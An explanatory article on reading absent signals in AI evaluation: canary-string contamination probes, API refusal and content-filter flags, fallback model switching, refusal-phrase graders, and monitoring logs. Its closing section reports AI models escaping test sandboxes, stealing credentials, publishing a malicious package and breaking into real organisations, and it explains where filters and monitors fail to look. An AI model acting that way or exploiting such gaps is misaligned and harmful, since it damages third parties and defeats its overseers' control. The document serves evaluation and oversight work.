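Even if a camera is secure, its signature can confirm only that a particular device recorded the light that reached its sensor. The scene may have been staged, or the photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen. The signature is also stored in the same kind of manifest as an AI generator's, so the same uploads and screenshots can strip it. Capture signing is therefore most useful when the photographer can send the original file directly to the person who checks it, as a reporter can with a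 newsroom or a witness with a court.

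## Reading a canary-string test that finds nothing

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure and compare AI models. When its questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well by remembering answers instead of working them out. To guard against this, a benchmark's makers can add a long random string of characters, called a canary string, to their files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to write out the string, a check that *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes as a way to detect contamination.

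The string is too long to guess, so a model that writes it correctly without searching the web was almost certainly trained on text that contains it. If a model can't write it, clean training data is only one of several possible explanations.

### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models that researchers released in 2022. They meant the string to appear in every task file and in any discussion of the benchmark. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks used longer strings that contained this one. A developer who filtered for the BIG-bench string would remove those benchmarks' files too.

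The filtering often failed or never happened. The post reports that the string turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which Google and Anthropic released in November 2025. Comparable reports on 2026 models are hard to find. We can infer little about those models from this, because the testers are mostly volunteers, and someone who fails to get the string out of a model has little reason to publish.

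For GPT-4, there is also evidence about the test questions themselves. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays the results of a test of GPT-4's base model, the version OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant. The model reproduced the canary string and also recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 tasks. It may also have been trained on the other 15, since a model can learn from a file without being able to recite it.

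### Why a model may not know the string

Whether a model knows the string and whether it trained on the test questions are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Model reproduces the string | Model can't reproduce the string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It trained on the test questions | Tagged files got into the training data | Copies without the string got in |
| It did not | The string came from other documents, such as blog posts | The developer filtered out the tagged files, and no other copies got in |

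The string may also have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or later training may have made the model less likely to recite it. The tester may also have worded the request badly.

Anyone who pastes a question into a forum, translates it or posts a worked solution is likely to leave the string behind, and the resulting copies can matter a great deal. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the test text better than the study estimated clean training could ever achieve.

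The two uses of the string also interfere with each other. If a developer removes every document that contains the string, the model won't have learned it, whether or not untagged copies of the questions remained in the training data. In the invented example below, an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

| What the developer filters out | String reproduced if the model trained on the questions | String reproduced if it didn't | Suspicion if the model fails to produce the string | Suspicion if it succeeds |
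| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Documents containing the string | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Documents containing the questions | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A failed probe is strong evidence of clean training only if the developer did no filtering. If the developer used a string filter, the probe tests whether the filter worked, and silence is equally likely whether or not training was contaminated (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the developer used a text filter, the model still picks up the string from blog posts and other tagged documents, so even a successful probe is no evidence of contamination. An outsider who doesn't know the policy has to average over the possibilities. If no filter and a string filter seem equally likely, and contamination is equally likely under either, a failed probe lowers the estimated probability of contamination from 50% to about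 37%.

### Filtering by string or by text

Google chose the policy in the last row. Dave Orr, an AI product manager there, confirmed that the company does not filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that the string can appear in other posts, so Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of it is poor evidence that the model trained on BIG-bench.

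*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's approach is weaker than filtering by string. Its author expects it to miss benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to exclude, blog posts in which a model works through benchmark problems, and ornithologists' discussions of the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. A commenter who reported direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger because it should catch the worked problems and the hummingbird question even on pages without a canary string. When asked whether Gemini would then know nothing about distinctive questions that people discuss online, the commenter called the filter imperfect but "pretty good" and, like the author, gave no miss rate.

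A string filter works on benchmarks the developer has never heard of, but only if whoever copied the text kept the string. Text matching can find copies that lack the string, but the developer needs the benchmark's text, and the copy has to resemble it. The commenter would have preferred to use both, which seems right, since each method covers much of what the other misses.

Anthropic reported using both for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, lists three filters:

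1. Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks it uses.
2. For longer test items, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens and removed documents with more than a 40% overlap with a benchmark.
3. It removed documents containing the BIG-bench canary string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, sometimes along with associated documents.

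Staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of the benchmarks. But Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, and according to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's public statements aren't enough to fully reconstruct how it got into the data.

Anthropic also found that the training data contained rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark. Filters could miss this material because a page that discusses one question falls short of the five-pair rule, and a rewrite that changes one token in every 20 leaves no 20-token run intact. On one AIME question, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. The model then answered 237, which was correct but didn't follow from its working. Anthropic suggested that people attach canary strings to published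 model responses as well as to tests.

### Tests that look for the questions themselves

Several contamination tests don't need a canary string. One of them, the partial-prompt test, gives a model the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether it writes the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured this test's errors on seven models with public weights.

False alarms depended on how much of the question the model saw. Given the first 80% of the words, the models exactly completed 8.6% of questions from the 2025 and 2026 AIME papers, and 6.2% of those from the 2026 paper, which is newer than all seven models. Given 40% or 60% of the words, they completed no questions exactly. AIME questions typically end with a short request that is easy to predict, such as "Find m+n".

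Misses are harder to measure, because someone has to know what a model trained on. Anand's best evidence concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a model DeepSeek fine-tuned from it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In an earlier study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and completed 54.6% of the questions exactly. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed 2.6%, about the same as unrelated models. The fine-tuned model may have kept some benefit from the leaked questions while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand does not call this proof.

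Anand also looked at Olmo 3, using the public training data of its predecessor as a stand-in. A looser version of the test flagged 1 of 28 questions that appeared in a large collection of web text and 16 of 163 that appeared nowhere in the data searched. These numbers are small, but they make the absence of a flag about 1.07 times as likely for questions that appeared as for those that didn't, so it is essentially no evidence either way. Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence.

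A more demanding test produced the clearest positive results so far. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a typo. It also reproduced 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers.

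The strict matching that makes these findings convincing also makes the test miss a lot of contamination. The same model reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, probably because the researchers counted a problem only if the model also wrote HumanEval+'s own reference solution word for word. Someone who had checked only HumanEval+ could have thought the model had little contamination.

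How the tester asks can matter just as much. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades AI agents with hidden tests, and the researchers looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, knew the rules in those tests. The model stated apparent hidden rules on 14% of tasks while solving them normally, and on 52% when the researchers prompted it to list its instructions. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be good guesses. In one task, the model listed the vocal ranges for a Bach-style harmony, which a musician might also assume. For the previous version, Kimi K3, the figures were 2% and 9%.

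Other detectors measure how confidently a model predicts a text, on the assumption that it finds text from its training easier to predict. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks and used ten detectors to tell the two halves apart. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. Several simple detectors scored about 73%. The best averaged 89%, but it needs access to the kind of data the developer used, which outsiders rarely have.

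The table converts these scores into likelihood ratios for a single question. The conversion assumes that the detector's readings follow bell curves of equal width and that the tester accepts a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detection score | Seen questions caught | Likelihood ratio of silence | A 50% suspicion becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89% | 54% | 0.48 | 33% |
| 73% | 22% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 50% | 5% | 1 | 50% |

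A tester can combine weak evidence from many questions, but only if the detector does better than chance. Wang and colleagues found that further training brought detectors closer to chance. When they trained a contaminated model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the gap in its confidence between seen and unseen questions shrank. The model still had an unfair advantage, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model with the same later training and no leaked questions. When they instead trained advanced reasoning models on benchmark questions and worked solutions as a final step, nearly all the detectors did no better than chance.

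*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, which measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes sample questions from a data set. The samples usually make the model more confident about an unfamiliar data set, but can make it less confident about one it was trained on.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that detection can show contamination but can't show its absence. Like the slogan about absence of evidence, this is logically too strong. But a test's miss rate depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outsider can't find out if the model is closed. Angulo et al. recommend that evaluators who can't rule out contamination report it as "unknown".

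How much an undetected leak matters depends on what the score is for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its measure on 74 models that researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, then applied it to 47 public models. Contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts, leaving the ranking intact. This makes an undetected leak less of a problem for a customer choosing between models, but an inflated score can still mislead an evaluator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

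There are exceptions even for rankings. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last of the four base models when the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, and its average dropped from 85% to 69%. (This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions honestly.)

### What a recent system card discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no decontamination section like the one in the Claude Opus 4.5 card. It mentions "deduplication and classification" among the methods for cleaning training data. It also says that the 113 software engineering tasks in DeepSWE were written from scratch to avoid contamination, and an appendix gives the blocklist used for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that the model took with and without tools. A reader can't confirm from the card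 that Anthropic still uses its decontamination filters, but the missing section doesn't show that it has dropped them.

Such omissions are normal. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine what 38 documents disclosed about the first capability score each reported. None of the 12 system cards among them mentioned any control against the test questions themselves getting into the training data. Angulo and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to the format, since a card covers dozens of tests in limited space. The omission is therefore weak evidence about what the developer did.

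### Measuring without a tag

If an evaluator can't establish what a model was trained on, they can use questions that are unlikely to be in the training data. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can get an answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

| Route | What reaches the model | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keeping the test private |
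| Derivative | The source the question came from | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | Questions still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern | Altered or newly generated questions |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Network isolation and a review of transcripts |

Keeping a test set private can stop a model from training on the test itself, but the model may still have trained on the material behind the questions, such as the published case reports used to write a private genetics test. Privacy is also hard to keep, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 data sets by entering them into the web interfaces of closed models.

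Google DeepMind (2026) and several partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, are trying to close this gap with what they call a double-blind evaluation. They test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically protected environment, so nobody can use the questions to improve later models. The evaluator still has to trust the environment and assume that the questions had not already leaked.

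Questions written after the training cutoff don't need to be kept secret. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that OpenAI reported a strong GPT-4 result on problems from the programming site Codeforces and claimed there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the more recent ones. Newer problems can be harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

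This method assumes that the developer states the cutoff correctly and that later training adds nothing newer. It also assumes that new questions are new, but some 2025 AIME questions closely resembled questions that were online before the contest. New questions also become unsuitable for testing models with later cutoffs. The February 2026 AIME was safe to use for the seven models that Anand tested, but Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026.

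A matched variant is a known question with altered details, and a lower score on the variant suggests that the model had relied on the original. MaxxBench, for instance, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the variants, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that scores will carry over to slightly different tasks.

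The comparison assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals. An evaluator can check this by testing a model older than the benchmark, since a similar drop there would point to difficulty rather than memory. Equal scores on both versions are reassuring only if the changes make a remembered answer wrong and the model hasn't trained on many similar variants. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines how training on reworded copies of some questions can raise scores on others from the same benchmark.

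None of these substitutes works if a model can look up the answers during the test. Anthropic first reported a score of 83.97% for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. An improved detector then flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means, and Anthropic lowered the score to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved 8 of them. The evaluator has the test transcripts but not the training data, and can search the transcripts again whenever detectors improve.

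## Reading a response with no refusal or filter flag

AI companies have two main ways to stop a model from helping with a harmful request. They train the model to decline, which it usually does in a sentence or two of ordinary text. They also run filters, often classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), that check the request or the answer and can block either. An answer with no refusal and no filter flag may be harmless, but it may also be one that a filter wrongly passed or that no filter checked.

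### How an application learns of a refusal

Most applications reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each reply has a status code, where 200 means the request succeeded and 400 means the server rejected it. The reply also has a field that records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic calls this field the stop reason, and Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, calls it the finish reason.

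Providers differ in how they report a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block by one of Claude's classifiers gets its own stop reason, but a refusal that Claude writes itself arrives as ordinary text. OpenAI's software library has a separate content type for the model's own refusals, described in *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*. OpenAI also lists "content_filter" among the reasons a response can be incomplete.

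| What happened | What the application receives | Status code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifier blocked a request or answer | Stop reason `refusal`, usually with a policy category | 200 |
| Claude itself declined | Ordinary text | 200 |
| Azure's filter blocked a request | Error with the code `content_filter` | 400 |
| Azure's filter blocked an answer | Finish reason `content_filter` | 200 |
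| OpenAI's filter cut an answer short | Incomplete response with the reason `content_filter` | 200 |
| OpenAI's model declined | Separate refusal item | 200 |

An engineer who watches only for error codes would miss five of these six. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns about this and notes that when a customer submits requests as a batch, the results list refused requests as "succeeded". Anthropic advises customers to count refusals as a separate signal.

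The second row causes the most trouble because software has to interpret the words to recognise the refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from June 2026, puts the model's own refusals under the stop reason `refusal` as well, while the November table lists them as ordinary text, so an application should handle both.

OpenAI may also hold an answer back while it runs an extra check. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the text starts to appear if the check passes, and none appears if it fails. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, see a notice during the check, but for API requests OpenAI mentions only a longer wait. An API customer therefore can't tell an answer that passed an extra check from one that was just slow.

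### When Azure's filter does not run

Azure's filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering* stated this policy in 2024, and the November 2025 version has the same wording. The April 2026 version, *Content filtering overview*, keeps the policy, stating that "your request still completes without content filtering".

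In Microsoft's sample of such a response, the status code is 200, the finish reason is an ordinary one and the text is all there. The only difference is an extra error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that looks only for a bad result will overlook it:

```
needed  = ["hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm"]
results = choice.get("content_filter_results", {})

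# Fragile: looks for a bad result
if any(results.get(c, {}).get("filtered") for c in needed):
    block(choice)
else:
    show(choice)
```

During an outage, `results` holds the error object and no verdicts. The code finds no category marked as filtered, so it shows the answer. A safer version requires a completed check:

```
# Safer: looks for a completed check
if choice["finish_reason"] == "content_filter":
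    block(choice)
elif "error" not in results and all(
        results.get(c, {}).get("filtered") is False for c in needed):
    show(choice)
else:
    treat_as_unscreened(choice)
```

What to do with an unscreened answer depends on the application, but the code at least knows that it has one.

The fragile version would still be unreliable with a search for the error object added, because Microsoft has changed the object's location. The 2024 and 2025 pages put it in `content_filter_result`, and the 2026 page puts it in `content_filter_results`. Code that checks the wrong field finds no error and continues as if the filter had run. The safer version would find no verdicts in the wrong field either, but it would treat every answer as unscreened, so somebody would soon notice the mistake. It also needs Azure's annotations, which give a verdict for each category, because without them a response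 that passes the filter may contain no filter details.

Even when a check has completed, `filtered` records only whether Azure blocked something, so it can be false when the check found harmful content. If a customer sets the filter to block only content of medium or high severity, a low-severity answer comes back with `filtered` set to false. Approved customers can also choose a mode that reports the severity without blocking anything.

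An answer that comes with the error object is like a session that a monitor skipped, so the missing flag is no reason to suspect it less. If the filter is more likely to time out on harmful answers, for example because they are longer, the error should raise suspicion. Microsoft doesn't report how often the filter times out or on what kind of content.

A sample application that Microsoft published in 2026 as teaching material prints whatever the model returns unless the call raises an error, without checking whether the filter ran. That design is enough to demonstrate a blocked request, which is the sample's purpose, but a developer who copied it would show users unfiltered answers during a filter outage.

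A warning can also be missing because a working filter hasn't checked the text yet. Azure normally checks each chunk of text before releasing it, but the 2024 documentation also describes an asynchronous mode, for approved customers, that shows text immediately and checks it afterwards. The warning may come up to about 1,000 characters late. In one sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the song starts to appear before the filter stops it as protected material. This mode also reports `check_offset`, which marks how far the filter has checked. Text after that point hasn't been checked, so the lack of a warning about it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

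### Requests that no filter examines

Some requests never reach a filter because of the model, interface or language the customer uses. Unlike an outage, this gap may not be temporary, and the responses usually look normal.

- Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 does not. The lack of a classifier refusal from Mythos 5 is no evidence about the request.
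- OpenAI has a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it covers requests through the company's Responses API but not those through its Chat Completions API, where other safety checks still apply.
- Azure's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.
- Microsoft trained and tested the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others.
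- On Azure, the check for those four categories applies to the user's latest message. Microsoft offers a separate check for malicious instructions hidden in documents, but developers have to mark which parts of the prompt are documents, as Microsoft explains.

Agents add more gaps because much of their activity is exchanging messages with tools. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a custom set of filters on an agent completely replaces the underlying model's filters. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose filters check for violence only in the user's request and the final answer. Nothing scans what that agent sends to its tools or what they send back, even if the model's own filters are set to do so.

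Correct settings don't guarantee coverage either. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported attaching a filter to a model and trying to trigger every category through an agent that used the model. The filter never triggered. A Microsoft support moderator replied that the filter worked when someone tested the model directly, that the agent route might not be enforcing it, and that other users had reported the same problem. Klymok found the gap by sending requests that the filter should have blocked. Ordinary requests would not have revealed it, because an agent with a working filter would have responded the same way.

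### Tests that look for refusal phrases

Safety researchers often need to count how many of a model's answers to harmful requests gave real help. The easiest method is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count every answer without one as harmful.

Checking a response against a list of refusal phrases can misclassify it in either direction. A response with none of the phrases may be evasive, mistaken or too vague to use, or the model may have declined in words that aren't on the list. A model can also apologise, add a warning and then give the requested instructions. An agent's wording is even less reliable evidence of what it did, because it can write an apology after it has already sent the harmful email.

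In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by comparing several automatic judges with the majority verdict of human experts on 300 answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the judges' error rates, assuming a 50% chance, before the judge's verdict, that an answer is harmful.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Suspicion if judged harmful | Suspicion if judged harmless |
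| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase matching | 9.1% | 64.2% | 59% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.5% | 11.6% | 89% | 6% |

A missing refusal phrase was only weak evidence that an answer was harmful, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Finding a refusal phrase was more informative, but roughly one in eleven harmful answers contained one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to phrase matching, because a third of the answers were to harmless requests, and the method counts a helpful answer to a harmless request as a successful attack. Phrase matching would do better on harmful requests alone.

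In another early study, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that mistakes of this kind had made attacks look stronger than they were. They built a grader that scores a refusal 0 and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are. Many published jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, scored much lower than their inventors had reported. Some also made a model that hardly ever refuses give worse answers. The prompts evidently removed some of the model's competence along with its refusals, and a search for refusal phrases can't detect that loss of competence.

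More recent graders measure what the model achieved. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly, Dziemian and colleagues, 2025) gives agents harmful tasks with simulated tools, checks which steps they completed, and counts refusals separately. For chat answers, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) scores safety and helpfulness separately, so a vague answer and a detailed one can get different scores even when neither contains a refusal.

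Grading by achievement creates the opposite problem in tests of what a model can do. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a refusal typically scores zero in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, so it looks the same as a genuine failure. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 40, and a classifier blocks the other 20. The report would give a score of 40%, but the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the blocked tasks, so its ability without the classifier is between 40% and 60%. Someone deciding whether the model is dangerous needs the whole range, especially if a thief or a trusted customer could use it without the classifier.

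Inspect has an option that turns each refusal into an error. By default, the first error stops the entire test, so evaluators who want complete results have to set Inspect to continue after errors. The option can also fail silently. If an outside agent program runs in the same process as Inspect and catches all errors from its model calls, the refusal error won't reach Inspect. Running the program in a separate sandbox avoids this.

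### Answers from a different model

A provider may pass a request to another model, often a less capable one, instead of refusing it. The user gets an ordinary answer, so the only evidence of the switch is what the provider reports.

If a developer turns on the fallback option and a classifier declines a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's API can send the request to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The response then names the model that answered, includes a "fallback" block where one model took over from the other, and lists every attempt in its usage record.

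The fallback block is the most conspicuous of the three but the least reliable. After a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. The responses to these requests have no fallback block because no model declined the requests. In a 20-turn conversation that switches at turn 3 and stays switched, the second model writes 18 answers but the block appears only once. Software that counts blocks would wrongly attribute the other 17 to Fable 5.

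The model's name can also be misleading. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer halfway through, the stream already began with the name of the model the developer requested. Software has to read the end of the stream, or the fallback block, to identify which model finished the answer.

If an evaluator doesn't notice a switch, part of the score reported for one model comes from another model's responses. Inspect counts the switched responses in each test item, including those without a fallback block, so the evaluator can exclude them or report them separately.

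OpenAI has handled model switches differently in Codex and ChatGPT. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described how Codex sent requests with signs of suspicious hacking activity to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Users saw a notice, and the new model's name appeared in the API logs. The Decoder reported on a ChatGPT pilot that automatically sent emotional or sensitive requests to a stricter model, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covered complaints from paying users who accused the company of doing this secretly.

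If a provider promises to report every switch to another model, an unchanged model name is good evidence that no switch took place. Without that promise, an unchanged name is evidence only about the kinds of switch the provider has chosen to report. An outsider can sometimes detect unreported switches by comparing the style or quality of answers, but this requires many answers.

### Partial help without notice

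The same model can also give less help than it is capable of, sometimes because its developer wants it to. Yuan and colleagues describe training models to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. If a user asks about something with both harmless and dangerous uses, such a model may explain the general principles and leave out the operational details. OpenAI wants its models to be open about this, but if a model doesn't mention what it left out, none of the fields described above will show the omission.

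Other short answers have innocent causes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty responses from Claude that end normally. They typically occur when a developer adds text right after a tool's output, which leads the model to treat its turn as finished. An answer that stops in the middle of a list may have reached its length limit, and a stop reason of `max_tokens` would confirm this.

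The most common stop reason, `end_turn`, means only that Claude finished naturally. If the model name is also unchanged, that is good evidence that no classifier blocked the response and that Anthropic's fallback system didn't switch models. It is almost no evidence about whether the answer was the model's best, because a deliberately weak answer also ends naturally.

To detect weakened help, a tester needs tasks with checkable answers, each in a neutral version and a version that mentions a sensitive subject. Suppose a model solves 45 of 50 programming tasks in the neutral version and 30 of the same 50 in the sensitive one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so it suggests weakened help even if the model never refused. A drop from 45 to 43 could not be distinguished from chance, so even a careful test could miss a small reduction in quality.

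A large gap may also arise because the added wording distracted the model or made the task harder to understand. The tester can check for this by adding equally long wording about a harmless subject to the same tasks. If the model still solves about 45, the sensitive subject probably caused the drop.

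## Reading monitoring logs and incident records that show nothing

Companies that run AI agents usually keep a transcript of what each agent did, and many use a monitor to search the transcripts for problems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic searched its transcripts several times and published what each search found, so readers can judge how strong the evidence for "nothing else" was at each stage.

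### Four reasons for an empty alert list

An empty alert list has four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | Record that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happened | A test agent stays inside its sandbox | None on its own |
| Nobody logged the activity | An agent uses a tool that writes no log | A record from another system, such as network traffic |
| Nobody examined the log | The monitor reads only a sample | A list of examined transcripts, compared with a list of all transcripts |
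| The monitor examined the log and missed the problem | The monitor believes an agent's false claim that its target is simulated | A second examination by a different method |

No single record can prove that nothing happened. An overseer can only make the other three explanations unlikely.

To look for unlogged activity, a company needs a count that doesn't come from the log. If its servers handled 10,000 requests from agents and the transcripts account for 9,700, the company can look for what the missing 300 have in common.

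A large amount of activity can go unexamined. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractors' exchanges. The lack of alerts was no evidence about what those exchanges contained, just as it is no evidence about sessions that a monitor skips.

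### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, without the filters that normally block such activity. The test environment had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

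Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it the week before. OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue.

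An incident record can be empty even when monitors raised alerts, because staff may have dismissed them all. Anyone relying on such a record should ask to see the dismissed alerts and the reasons for dismissing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer.

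On 28 July, OpenAI added that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large in scale. The same update listed smaller cases, in which the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and had entered a few more accounts in other evaluations. The negative result covered only activity of comparable severity or scale, and the review wasn't finished.

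### Anthropic's first search

Before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic knew of no comparable intrusion by its own models. That was weak evidence that none had occurred, because Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample. If it was 5% of runs, even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 95% of the intrusions that were confined to a single run. For an intrusion spread over four runs, the sample would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

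OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluation runs properly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes the review, which began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew about it.

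- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
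- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic found the incident only through its own review. The lack of outside complaints had therefore also been weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

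As of 30 July, Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents. If the search method worked, this was good evidence that those runs contained no others. To draw conclusions about all of Anthropic's hacking tests, a reader also needed the total number of relevant runs, to work out what share the review had covered.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of a further serious intrusion, and that the review would detect 90% of the intrusions it examined. If the review covered 95% of the places where an intrusion could be, finding nothing more would lower the reader's estimate to about 13%. If it covered only 60%, the estimate would fall to about 32%.

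### The batch that the search left out

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

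The omitted set contained a fourth intrusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, three months before the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July. The transcript had existed all along, but nobody had examined it.

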